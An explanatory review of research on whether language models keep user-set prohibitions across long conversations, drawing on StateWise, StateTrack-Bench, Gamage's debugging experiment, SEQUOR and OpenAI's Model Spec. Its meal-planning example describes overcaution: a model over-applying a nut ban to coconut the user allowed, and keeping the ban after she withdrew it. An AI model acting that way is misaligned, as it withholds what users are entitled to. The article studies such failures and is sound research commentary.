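# Do language models keep prohibitions stated early in a long conversation?

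## What it means for a prohibition to stay in force

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text in response to the text they receive. People often begin a conversation by setting rules for the rest of it, such as "answer in English", "don't mention our competitors" or "keep the recipes free of pork". A prohibition is a rule that forbids something. It stays in force if every later answer it covers obeys it, until the person who set it changes or withdraws it. Experiments on whether models manage this over dozens of exchanges are recent.

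Suppose a user is planning a week's meals, and her first message includes the line "suggest nothing with nuts, but coconut is fine". She then asks about breakfasts, shopping and how long cooked rice keeps. Thirty turns later, she asks for a curry.

The obvious way to break the prohibition is to include nuts, as in a korma thickened with ground cashews or a lentil curry recipe whose last line recommends toasted almonds. The model over-applies the prohibition if the user asks for a Thai green curry and it swaps the coconut milk for yoghurt "because of your nut rule", since she had expressly said that the rule didn't cover coconut. A third error is to follow the rule after she has withdrawn it. Suppose she wrote at turn 20 that her allergic guest had cancelled and nuts were fine again, but the model still leaves the cashews out of the korma and explains that it is keeping the dish nut-free.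 *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), a study of rules that users revise in mid-conversation, calls this relapse.

A model that always avoided anything even slightly nut-like would never break the prohibition, but it would also withhold coconut from a user who had allowed it and cashews from a user who had changed her mind. The compliance rate, the share of checked answers that obey the rule, therefore depends heavily on whether the test includes requests where coconut would be natural. Relapse is even harder to detect, because most curries contain no nuts anyway and a nut-free curry after the user withdraws the prohibition is weak evidence.

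A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. Before a model processes a message, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model's context window is the fixed maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Depth is the distance, in turns or tokens, between a rule and the answer being examined. The curry request comes at a depth of thirty turns, which could mean three thousand tokens of short questions or a hundred thousand tokens of pasted recipes, so two studies that both report thirty turns may have set very different tasks.

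Rules can also come from the operator, the company that builds a product on a language model. The operator can put instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation and that users normally don't see. A meal-kit company could place the nut rule there for all its customers. Terminology varies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how the company wants its models to behave, uses "system" for messages from OpenAI and "developer" for the operator's instructions.

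### Prohibitions, requirements and exceptions

A requirement, the counterpart of a prohibition, is a rule that something must appear or be done, such as "give quantities in grams" or "finish every recipe with a shopping list." A scope exception is a stated case in which a prohibition does not apply, such as coconut in the meal example.

The difference between a prohibition and a requirement is partly a matter of wording. "No bullet points" and "write in paragraphs" would produce nearly the same page. Among the sample rules in *StateWise*, a limit of 80 words is also a ban on exceeding 80, and the rule to answer only in JSON (a data format that other programs can read) also bans everything else. But the ban on the word "very", from the same collection, has no natural positive form. Even when a rule can be stated both ways, the two versions rarely match exactly. For example, a numbered list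 satisfies "no bullet points" but not "write in paragraphs". Anyone who finds that models keep one kind of rule better than the other therefore has to ask how much of the gap is due to the rules being prohibitions and how much is due to what they prohibit.

Prohibitions do seem to differ from positive instructions in more than wording. A model can satisfy "finish with a shopping list" by doing one thing in one place, but "nothing with nuts" applies to every ingredient of every dish, so a longer answer has more chances to break it. An empty answer breaks no prohibition, so a model could obey the nut rule by declining to suggest any curry. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) accounts for this in its benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, which gives an answer credit only if it does what the user has just asked and also obeys the rule.

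A person or a program must then decide whether an answer obeys the rule. A few lines of code can check for a banned word such as "very" or a limit of 80 words. A ban on nuts is harder to check, because a search for the letters "nut" flags coconut and nutmeg but misses cashews, praline and marzipan. For such rules, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict. The main judge in StateTrack-Bench is GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. It receives the whole dialogue, the rule and the answer, and returns a yes or no with a one-sentence reason. Doubtful cases count as violations. A model judge can recognise that marzipan contains nuts, but its own mistakes affect the score. GPT-5.4 was also one of the seven models that Zhu and Yuan tested, which seems to contradict their statement that no model judged its own answers.

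### When an instruction counts as a standing rule

Plenty of instructions are not meant to last, and a test that treated them as lasting would find failures everywhere. Zhu and Yuan set four conditions for what they call a persistent constraint, or standing rule:

- It remains active across turns.
- It is separable from the immediate task.
- At every turn where the researchers test it, some answer exists that would satisfy it.
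- It binds only until the user updates or revokes it.

In a restaurant search, "Find a Spanish restaurant" is an immediate request, which is finished once the model has found one. "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" creates a standing rule. If the user then tells the model to switch to French restaurants if there are no Spanish ones, that message updates the rule.

The nut rule fits this definition. It is separable from the task, because a curry recipe is a complete answer with or without the rule, whereas "make this korma without cashews" applies only to that one dish. The rule holds until the user withdraws it, so leaving out nuts after the withdrawal at turn 20 counts as an error, even if it looks cautious.

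A test of persistence should use requests that the model can meet without breaking the prohibition. If the user asks at turn 31 for marzipan, which is mostly almonds and sugar, no answer can give her marzipan and keep the rule. Scoring a broken rule here as a failure of persistence would be a mistake, because the two instructions conflict and the model has to give one of them up or ask which to follow.

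The four conditions don't specify how plainly a user must signal that a rule is meant to last. The restaurant rule opens with "for the rest of this search", but the meal planner's line has no such phrase, and a very literal reader could take it to cover only the first batch of suggestions. That reading seems wrong for a possible allergy, though it would be less far-fetched for a rule about tone or length. In any benchmark with loosely worded rules, some of the failures may be disagreements about how long a rule was meant to last.

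### When a later instruction meets an earlier one

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how a model should resolve conflicts such as the marzipan request. It gives every instruction a level of authority, with OpenAI's own rules above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. The model's own replies have no authority. Higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. Within a level, an instruction lapses if a later message contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, using common-sense cues such as the time between messages.

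The meal planner's rule against nuts stays in force through thirty turns about other things. It also stays in force after turn 12, when the model mistakenly proposed a walnut salad and she let it pass, because the model's earlier answers cannot change her instructions. She cancels the rule if she says "Nuts are fine again." But if the meal-kit company had set the rule in a developer message, her saying so would not be enough.

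OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists an updated chain of command among the changes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the versions and concluded that the hierarchy was fundamentally unchanged and that later commands still overwrite earlier ones at the same level.

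The new edition also contains an example very close to the marzipan problem. A user has asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The model should order it if the user says they want it despite the earlier instruction, and otherwise check first. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model needs to ask only once before ordering on confirmation, and it doesn't need to ask about cupcakes for a child's school class. The cupcakes work like an unstated scope exception, since the model has to infer that a class treat falls outside a rule about impulse orders.

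thezvi thinks this gives the later instruction too much power. A user should be able to tie themselves to the mast, he argues, with an earlier rule that makes a later override at least laborious. He has a point about prohibitions in particular, since people often set them precisely because they expect to want the forbidden thing later. But the lava cake matters for testing whichever side one takes. On OpenAI's account a bare contrary request does not withdraw the rule, and the right response to it is a question. A scoring scheme whose only verdicts are "obeyed" and "broke" has nowhere to put that question.

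*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec and covers its mainline Claude models. According to thezvi, it emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI writes rules of action. Both documents describe aims. Anthropic promises to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from its intentions, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported OpenAI's concession that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec.

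### Why a model stops following a rule

Suppose the model's korma recipe includes cashews, even though the user's first message ruled out nuts. One possible cause is that the rule is no longer in the context, in which case the model couldn't have followed it, however good it is at following instructions. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Model Spec that ChatGPT conversations can become too long for the model to process. The system then truncates them, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not notice. Other systems use compaction, which replaces older text with a summary, and the summary can omit the rule about nuts.

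A model may also be unable to restate a prohibition even though its text is present. Zhu and Yuan point to earlier research in which models had more trouble using information from the middle of a long prompt than from its beginning or end. This suggests that models would have less trouble with a rule from the first message than with one the user adds at turn 15, which is in the middle of the conversation by turn 31.

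A model can also break a rule that it can still state correctly. For example, it may correctly state a ban on cashews and still include them in a korma recipe. This is called knows-but-violates. Zhu and Yuan, who call the condition "State Integrity Collapse", classified 88.6% of the failures they observed this way. Better retrieval or a longer context window may help when the model can't access the rule, but knows-but-violates failures need different remedies because the model can already access it.

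To separate the causes, researchers use a recall probe, a question asking the model to restate its rules. Zhu and Yuan copy the conversation at the point of the test, then give the model the next request in one copy and the probe in the other. They keep the copies separate because asking about the rules in the scored conversation would remind the model of them. Comparing the copies can also reveal the reverse pattern, in which a model follows a rule it cannot state. For a prohibition, this last result is ambiguous, because a model that suggests a lentil curry without nuts may have left them out only because the dish doesn't usually contain them.

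A model can fail the probe because the rule has left the context or because the rule is still there but unused, and only checking the text the model actually received can distinguish the two cases. A correct restatement shows that the model could retrieve the rule when asked directly, but not that the rule had any effect while the model was writing the recipe. The "knows" in "knows-but-violates" therefore implies somewhat more than the probe can measure.

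### From single prompts to conversations

Early tests of instruction following did not make most of these distinctions. IFEval, from 2023, consists of 541 single prompts whose rules a program can check, so it does not test depth in a conversation. Multi-IF extended IFEval to three turns in 2024, and accuracy fell with every turn. SysBench, from the same period, measures how inconsistently models follow a system message. Varshney and Yadav, who review all three, note that users never amend or withdraw rules in Multi-IF. Their own conversations last only four to eight turns, but each includes at least one such change. StateTrack-Bench uses longer conversations, with up to twelve turns in its main set and up to fifty in smaller trials.

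## Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements? A 25-turn experiment and its challengers

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026), a researcher at the University of South Florida, argues that language models lose prohibitions as a conversation gets longer but keep requirements. Gamage ran a scripted debugging task 4,416 times across 12 models. The main figures come from Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral AI. It obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of its answers at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. At all three turns, every answer included an incident number that the same rules required.

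The experiment covers only formatting rules, and Gamage acknowledges that a ban on disclosing passwords might fade at a different rate or not at all. If prohibitions did generally fade faster than requirements, operators would have a problem, because many of the rules they most need a model to keep are prohibitions. A company that checked only whether the required tags still appeared would not notice the violations.

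### The scripted debugging task

The system prompt tells the model that it is helping a software team find the cause of a connection timeout in a web application. The model has tools for reading files and running commands, but they are mock-ups that always return the same text. At turn 2 it opens a policy file that lists eight rules as mandatory for the session.

Three of the rules require every response to begin with "STATUS:", contain the incident number INC-08453 and end with the tag "[AUDIT-OK]". The other five prohibit bullet points, headings marked with #, first-person words such as "I" and "my", code blocks and the word "however". Two of these prohibitions also include a positive instruction, because the model must use numbered lists instead of bullets and call itself "this agent".

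The debugging continues until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the user asks for a detailed technical summary of the incident, always in the same words. The answer comes 3 to 23 turns after the rules, and a short program checks it against each one. Each conversation is tested at only one turn, so Mistral's fall from 73% to 20% is a difference between groups of conversations that stopped at different turns. Most groups contain 30 conversations.

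Gamage also varied how much other text the model had to read. About half of the trials included descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, for jobs such as estimating server prices. The descriptions averaged 482 tokens each, adding nearly 10,000 tokens in total. Gamage also tested two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, with neutral padding in place of the descriptions, to show whether the descriptions' content matters or only their length.

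A program checks the responses, so the results don't depend on a model judge's opinions. But it applies the rules very literally. It counts any line that starts with a hyphen or an asterisk as a bullet point, so a numbered list with two details marked with hyphens under item 3 breaks the rule. It also accepts any five-digit incident number, even if the number is wrong.

A more serious doubt arises because the models get the rules from a file they open, not from the user or the system prompt, and they might treat the file as material to read rather than as orders to follow. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial at turn 5, only three turns after opening the file, so they seem more likely to have never adopted the whole list than to have forgotten part of it.

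### Most of the decline comes from one rule

Gamage reports rule-by-rule results for four of the 12 models. The table shows their compliance rates, in percent, at turns 5 and 25 without the added tool descriptions.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Requirements* | | | | |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
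| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
| *Prohibitions* | | | | |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No # headings | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
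| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

The ban on bullet points accounts for most of the decline. Compliance with it falls at every check for both Mistral (73, 53, 37, 33, 27 and 20%) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Mistral also starts to use code blocks. Compliance with the bans on headings, the first person and "however" hardly changes. These three rules have 144 compliance rates across the four models and six turns, with and without the added tools. Only one is below 90%, Mistral's 87% for headings at turn 25.

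The drop in "omission compliance" from 73% to 33% that Gamage reports in the abstract is for a single rule. Averaged over all five prohibitions, Mistral's compliance falls from 95% at turn 5 to 80% at turn 16 and 71% at turn 25, while its average for the three requirements stays at 98% or above. The gap between prohibitions and requirements still widens as the conversation goes on, but it is much smaller than the gap for that single rule.

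The gap disappears in Qwen, which added the closing tag to only 17 to 47% of its answers, depending on the turn and the condition. As a result, without the added tools, its average for requirements is lower than its average for prohibitions at every turn Gamage checked, though only slightly by turn 25 (78% against 79%). Nemotron 120B, from the chip company NVIDIA, follows prohibitions almost as well at turn 25 (91% on average) as at turn 5 (95%), while its average for requirements rises from 46% to 96%. Nemotron included the incident number in only 37% of its answers at turn 5, which is hard to reconcile with Gamage's summary that the "STATUS:" line and the incident number hold at or above 93% in all models at all depths.

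The headline p-value, below 10⁻³³, comes from a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which here compares how often the two kinds of rule fail among conversations of the same length and condition. A large gap would produce a very small p-value even if it never grew, so this result doesn't show that prohibitions fade faster either. Gamage uses a separate regression to test whether the gap grows with depth. The result for Mistral is much weaker (p = 0.040). Nemotron's is highly significant, but a gap can also grow because compliance with requirements improves. Gamage could not estimate the growth reliably for Qwen, because with the added tools Qwen's compliance with the bullet ban was close to zero from the start.

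These p-values may also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Gamage ran every model at temperature zero, where it picks the most likely next token instead of sampling, and the mock tools always return the same text. The 30 conversations in a group are therefore probably near-copies of one another, which carry less information than 30 different conversations would.

The bullet ban may simply be harder than the other rules, so Gamage compares rules in pairs of supposedly equal difficulty. The hard pair is the incident number and the bullet ban. At turn 25, with the added tools, Mistral included the incident number in 100% of its answers but obeyed the bullet ban in only 20%. The easy pair is the closing tag and the ban on "however", and here all four models obey the prohibition at least as often as the requirement. Qwen avoided "however" in 90% of its answers and added the tag in 37%,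 while Nemotron did so in 100% and 67%. If the hard pair counts as evidence that requirements last longer, the easy pair must count as evidence against it. It is also doubtful that the two rules in the hard pair are equally difficult, since a model can add an incident number to any sentence but has to reorganise a whole summary to avoid bullets.

### A request that invites bullet points

The closing request makes the bullet ban especially hard to keep because the user wants material that chat models tend to put in a list unprompted: the full timeline, the order in which the backup systems took over, and the affected components, with details from the logs and configuration files. The request gives a model very little reason to use the word "however".

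A model at turn 25 has also probably read more files than a model at turn 5, so its summary is likely to be longer, with more lines where a bullet could appear. Gamage concedes that the analysis doesn't adjust for answer length, so some of the decline may come from longer answers rather than a weaker rule. Asking for a summary of fixed length at each turn tested would settle this.

For the other eight models, Gamage reports only the share of trials in which at least one rule was broken. Without the added tools, that share rises from 3% to 47% in Llama 3.3 70B and from 23% to 70% in Claude 3 Haiku, while in GPT-4.1 it fluctuates between 3% and 33%. Some models do follow the policy less well as the conversation goes on, but because this measure combines requirements and prohibitions, it can't show which kind of rule they stop following.

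The exception is Google's Gemma 4 31B, which broke the bullet ban in two of 185 trials with the added tools and broke no rules in the 178 trials without them. Gemma received the same list-shaped request as the other models, so neither the request nor 23 turns of debugging makes failure inevitable. Gamage doesn't know the reason and suggests several, including that the server running Gemma might re-insert the system prompt at every step. But re-inserting it wouldn't help Gemma follow the rules, because they are in the policy file and the system prompt doesn't repeat them.

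### Safe Turn Depth

Gamage condenses the decline into a figure for operators, the Safe Turn Depth. It is the turn at which compliance with the bullet ban falls through 50% in the condition with added tools, found by drawing a straight line between neighbouring checks. Mistral's compliance was 53% at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13. The line therefore drops 16 points in three turns and reaches 50% after the first three of those points:

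$$10 + 3 \times \frac{53 - 50}{53 - 37} \approx 10.6$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7 turns, and turn 5 is the earliest one tested, so the real crossing could be earlier. With the added tools, Mistral's compliance was 50% at turn 5 and then rose slightly to 53%. "Safe" is a poor name for the crossing, because the model breaks the rule in half of its answers at that point.

Qwen's Safe Turn Depth is 7.1 according to Gamage, but this number can't come from the condition in the definition. With the added tools, Qwen obeyed the bullet ban in 10% of its answers at turn 5 and never in more than 13%, so it was below 50% from the first check. The 7.1 follows from the condition without added tools, where compliance fell from 60% at turn 5 to 37% at turn 10:

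$$5 + 5 \times \frac{60 - 50}{60 - 37} \approx 7.2$$

The unrounded rates, 18 and 11 answers out of 30, give 7.1. In the experiment, Qwen broke the rule nine times out of ten at turn 5, but an operator who attached many tools to it and trusted the 7.1 figure would expect it to keep the rule more often than not for seven turns.

Nemotron's entry is more misleading. With the added tools, it obeyed the ban in only 23 to 43% of its answers, depending on the turn. Gamage lists Nemotron's Safe Turn Depth as more than 25 because the noisy figures never cross the 50% threshold in a steady decline. Anyone choosing a model for a long session by this number would pick Nemotron over Mistral.

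Turns may not be the right unit. When Gamage put both tokens and turns into a regression, the number of tokens predicted failure and the number of turns added nothing (p = 0.78). Gamage therefore suggests that operators convert the threshold into a token budget, about 15,000 tokens for Mistral. But the padding condition suggests that content matters more than the amount of text, because neutral text accounted for only 38% of the effect of the tool descriptions in Gemini and none of it in Llama. There are no rule-by-rule results for Gemini or Llama, so it is unclear whether the content or the amount of text weakened compliance with the bullet ban in Mistral and Qwen.

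Gamage recommends a reminder before the Safe Turn Depth, at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. Gamage states in the April 2026 preprint that this restores compliance, but none of its three conditions included a reminder. Gamage extrapolated the intervals from the decline in compliance, assuming that a repeated rule works as well as a fresh one. In the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Gamage goes further and claims to "show" that reminders restore compliance. That abstract describes the same 4,416 trials in three conditions, so it is unclear where reminders could have been tested.

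### Fading attention or self-imitation

Gamage's preferred explanation is attention. To produce a token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to one. As the conversation grows, the policy file shares that fixed total with more text. According to Gamage, the model can still follow a requirement because it only has to repeat something it wrote a moment ago, but to follow a prohibition it has to resist its habits at every step, and eventually the file has too little weight to keep it doing that.

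The idea is older than this experiment. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, described a decay in the attention that models give to the system prompt during a dialogue, and proposed a correction named split-softmax. Let π be the share of attention that falls on the system prompt. Split-softmax raises it to πᵏ, where k is a number between 0 and 1, and shrinks all other weights so that the total is still one:

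$$\alpha'_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_{\text{prompt}}, \qquad \alpha'_{\text{other}} = \frac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{\text{other}}$$

Here α is a single token's weight before the correction and α′ is its weight afterwards. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. With k = 1 nothing changes, and with k = 0 the model attends only to the system prompt. Intervening in this way on the policy file would directly test Gamage's explanation. Gamage calls the explanation a hypothesis because the commercial services used in the experiment don't expose attention weights.

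Attention alone doesn't explain the pattern very well. All eight rules are in one short file, so they should lose weight at about the same rate, but Mistral largely stopped following two of them and kept following the rest. The explanation works only if bullets and code blocks are also much stronger habits than the word "however". That is plausible, but then the strength of the habit explains as much as the difference between forbidding and requiring.

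The main alternative explanation is self-imitation, in which the model copies its own earlier answers. Each answer that begins with "STATUS:" gives the model an example to copy, while an answer without bullets contains nothing as distinctive. Imitation could also speed up the loss of a prohibition, because if a bulleted list slips into the answer at turn 10, the model may copy it at turn 16.

Gamage gives imitation a secondary role, arguing that if it sustained compliance with requirements, compliance should have been high from turn 5 onwards, which was not always true in Nemotron and Mistral. But a model can only imitate what it has already written, so one would expect compliance to be unreliable at first and improve as examples accumulate. The data fit this pattern. Nemotron's compliance with the incident-number rule rose from 37% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 25, and with the added tools Mistral's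 compliance with the "STATUS:" rule rose from 73% to 100%. Imitation could also explain Qwen's trouble with the closing tag, since a model that omits the tag from its first few answers then has those answers to copy. Gamage separates the tag from the other requirements because it supposedly leaves no visible trace in the output, which is puzzling, since "[AUDIT-OK]" is as visible as "STATUS:".

The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every extra turn adds both text that competes with the rules and another answer for the model to copy. Comparing conversations with and without the added tools helps a little, because their histories are identical. Qwen's compliance with the bullet ban at turn 5 is 60% without the tools and 10% with them, and its earlier answers can't explain that difference. Extra text alone can therefore reduce compliance. This doesn't show that it also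 causes the decline from turn 5 to turn 25, and by turn 25 the tools made no difference to Mistral, which obeyed the ban in 20% of its answers either way. Gamage leaves the question open in the preprint and proposes a test in which the model reaches a late turn with an artificial history of flawless answers. The ICML abstract instead presents lost attention as the reason prohibitions fail and self-reinforcement as the reason requirements last.

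Research on other tasks gives some support to imitation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models solved maths problems that the user revealed piece by piece. They did better when the researchers removed the models' earlier answers from the context, although this recovered only part of what they lost by not seeing the whole problem at once. In one case, a detail the model invented early on carried through several turns and led to a wrong result. Removing answers also shortens the context, so attention could still explain the improvement. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) compares the two effects and finds that a model's own history changes outcomes by more than a shorter context would explain.

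The same method would work on the debugging task. If only attention matters, deleting the model's earlier answers should help every rule, or at least harm none. If the model copies its earlier answers, deleting them should help the bullet ban wherever the model had already used bullets, but weaken the "STATUS:" rule by removing the examples of it.

### A replication with the opposite result

A preregistered replication on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found the reverse of Gamage's asymmetry. At a depth of 10, the model complied with requirements 0% of the time and with prohibitions 39% of the time. The hypotheses and analysis plan were publicly registered on 8 May 2026, before data collection, with a promise to publish whatever the outcome. The main study tested whether bracketed command words such as RESOLVE and AWAIT make an operator's rules last longer, using 9,000 sessions on two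 prohibitions at six depths. A further 1,800 sessions on requirements allow the comparison with Gamage.

The replication overstates the size of the reversal. It reports a swing of about 106 points, the difference between its own gap of −39 points and Mistral's gap of +67. But the 67-point gap is from turn 16 (100% minus 33%). At turn 10, Mistral's compliance with the bullet ban was 53%, so the gap was 47 points and the swing is about 86.

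It is also unclear whether compliance faded at all in DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that ignored a requirement from the start would also score 0% at a depth of 10, so showing that compliance faded requires the rate right after the rule was stated. A supplementary check on 200 sessions found that the filler conversation between the rules and the test repeated the rules' vocabulary word for word, so longer conversations contained more accidental reminders. With this filler, 60.6% of the results were ambiguous, and most of the ambiguity disappeared when neutral text replaced it. The reminders may have raised the 39% for prohibitions, or they may have lowered it, since mentioning a forbidden thing can also prompt a model to produce it.

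The replication counts against the general claim that models lose prohibitions because they are prohibitions. Its model kept prohibitions in 39% of cases and requirements in none, which would be very surprising if the claim were true. The replication doesn't show that Gamage's figures for Mistral are wrong, because it used a different model, different rules and different filler.

### Rules about how an answer ends

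Models also followed prohibitions comparatively well in an experiment with single prompts. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) used IFEval prompts, each with a task and a formatting rule, and added a second task such as a trivia question, a maths problem or an article to summarise. Three models, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered more than 8,000 prompts in total, and a program checked the formatting. The second task lowered compliance in every model. The largest average drop was 19.5 percentage points, for o4-mini when it also had to solve five maths problems.

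The losses depended heavily on the rule. With one added maths problem, compliance with the instruction to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 points in each of the other two models. Compliance with a ban on particular words did not fall in any model. Compliance with a ban on commas fell by 11 points, but only in DeepSeek-V3.1. Each rule was tested on only six prompts, with three runs of each, so the 50-point drop amounts to nine answers out of 18. Mittal advises readers to trust the overall pattern more than any single figure.

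Mittal's explanation is that the model can apply a ban at every token, while a closing phrase only becomes due after hundreds of tokens about something else. Gamage also observes that a prohibition applies at every step, but uses this to explain why prohibitions fail. Mittal's explanation fits one of Mittal's own results poorly, because the instruction to write everything in capitals also applies at every token but was among the most fragile, with losses of 17 to 22 points.

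The layout of the prompts may be part of the reason. The second task comes after the original one, introduced by the word "Additionally". Suppose the original prompt asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase. A model might end the essay with that phrase and then solve the maths problem underneath. The program would record a violation, although many users would think the model had done what they asked. This is less likely to happen with a ban on a particular word, because a maths solution is unlikely to contain the word.

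Even so, Mittal's finding fits the strangest result in the debugging task. Qwen began every answer with "STATUS:" and always included the incident number, but it usually left out the "[AUDIT-OK]" tag at the end. All three are requirements from the same file, so the difference between prohibitions and requirements can't explain this result, but their positions in the answer might. Mistral added the tag to at least 90% of its answers, so not every model has this problem. Swapping the two strings, so that answers begin with "[AUDIT-OK]" and end with "STATUS:", would show whether Qwen's omissions are due to the tag's position or the tag itself.

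Unlike Gamage, Mittal tested reminders. One version of the prompts put the rule at the top under a heading in capitals and ended with a one-sentence reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance was between 90 and 100%. Part of the improvement probably came from the model having less to do, because this version also dropped the original writing task. When the added task was a trivia question, for example, the average answer was 248 tokens long instead of 558.

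The reminder's benefit became unreliable when Mittal combined several rules in one prompt. The reminder raised the share of answers that obeyed all the rules by as much as 25 percentage points in some combinations and lowered it by as much as 20 in others, though Mittal tested each combination on only ten prompts. The policy file in the debugging task has eight rules, so a general reminder every seven or ten turns might help much less than Gamage expects.

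## Fifty turns of everyday requests: SEQUOR

Gamage's results come from eight formatting rules in one scripted debugging task. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected 1,446 rules that people had given to real chatbots and tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations. When the first message contained a single rule, compliance was on average 26 percentage points lower at turn 50 than at turn 1. When the user added two more rules later in the conversation, the share of answers that obeyed every rule in force fell by 63 points.

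SEQUOR shows that many models follow rules less reliably as a conversation goes on, across many kinds of request. It is much less informative about prohibitions, partly because its scores combine them with requirements and partly because of how the researchers chose the rules.

### Rules that models don't follow unasked

The rules come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations people had with chatbots between April and August 2023. A language model read the English conversations and extracted every rule about the form, style or structure of an answer, such as "Communicate completely in Dutch", "Write 2 paragraphs" and "Don't use any pronouns". The researchers removed duplicates and unsafe material, then tried each remaining rule on 100 sample tasks, using three models as judges.

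A rule had to make sense for at least 70% of the tasks, which excludes a demand for a Python function. It also had to ask for something models don't do by default. Four small models answered the tasks without seeing the rule, and every judge had to find that at least 70% of the answers broke it. "Answer in proper English" fails this test. Finally, the judges had to agree in at least 70% of cases on whether an answer obeyed the rule, which excludes "Write a creative response".

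The filter for default behaviour makes compliance more informative, because an answer is unlikely to omit the word "and" by coincidence, whereas a curry recipe could easily omit nuts. But the filter also removes most ordinary prohibitions, since a typical ban concerns something that most answers wouldn't contain anyway. The remaining bans require models to depart from normal writing. Of the 50 rules the paper prints as examples, only the bans on pronouns and on "and" are outright prohibitions, though a few others set limits, such as no word longer than nine letters.

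Canaverde and colleagues left out rules about the content of an answer because these were harder to extract and less widely applicable. They would therefore have excluded the nut rule before applying the filters.

### One day of questions, seven sets of rules

The simulated users are 200 personas, each with an occupation and interests. A language model wrote a daily agenda for each persona, and then questions the persona might ask an assistant during the day. No question depends on an earlier answer, so the user never reacts to a broken rule. Each persona asks the same 50 questions in every test, and only the rules change.

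The tests fall into five regimes, two of which come in five-turn and ten-turn versions, making seven conversations per persona and 1,400 in total. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, both averaged across all 11 models and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which ranked first overall. The figures for replaced and added rules are from the ten-turn versions.

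| Regime | Average | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule in the first message | −26 | −10.5 |
| Three compatible rules in the first message | −38 | −24 |
| One rule at a time, replaced every ten turns | −23 | −11.5 |
| One rule at first, a second at turn 11, a third at turn 21 | −65 | −40 |
| A mixture, with rules added or replaced at random intervals | −27 | −9 |

The 63 points the researchers report for added rules are probably an average of the five-turn and ten-turn versions. An answer counts as accurate only if it obeys all the rules in force, so a model that follows two of three rules gets no credit.

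The paper reports these declines with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. Each accuracy figure is normally a share of 200 conversations, so one conversation changes it by half a point. Of the 55 declines listed for individual models, 53 are exact multiples of 0.5, a pattern that relative declines would not produce.

The abstract gives much smaller declines of more than 11% for one rule, over 40% for several and more than 9% for the mixture. These look like Gemini's results, because its declines for added rules and for the mixture are exactly 40 and 9 points. The 11% fits less well, since Gemini lost 10.5 points with one rule, but it would be correct as a relative decline if Gemini started at about 95%. Readers who take the abstract's figures for averages will greatly overestimate how well the typical model held up.

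### Large differences between models

Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, lost 54.5 points with one rule and 93.5 points when more rules were added. It must therefore have followed the first rule in at least 93.5% of conversations at turn 1 and all three rules in at most 6.5% at turn 50. Model size does not reliably predict the decline. With one rule, a Qwen model of the same size lost 12.5 points, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-oss-120B lost 35.5.

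A small decline doesn't always mean that a model follows rules well, since a score that starts low has less room to fall. GLM-4.7-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, lost only 4.5 points with one rule, less than Gemini did. But in the mixture, only Gemini and the largest Qwen model stayed above 70% throughout.

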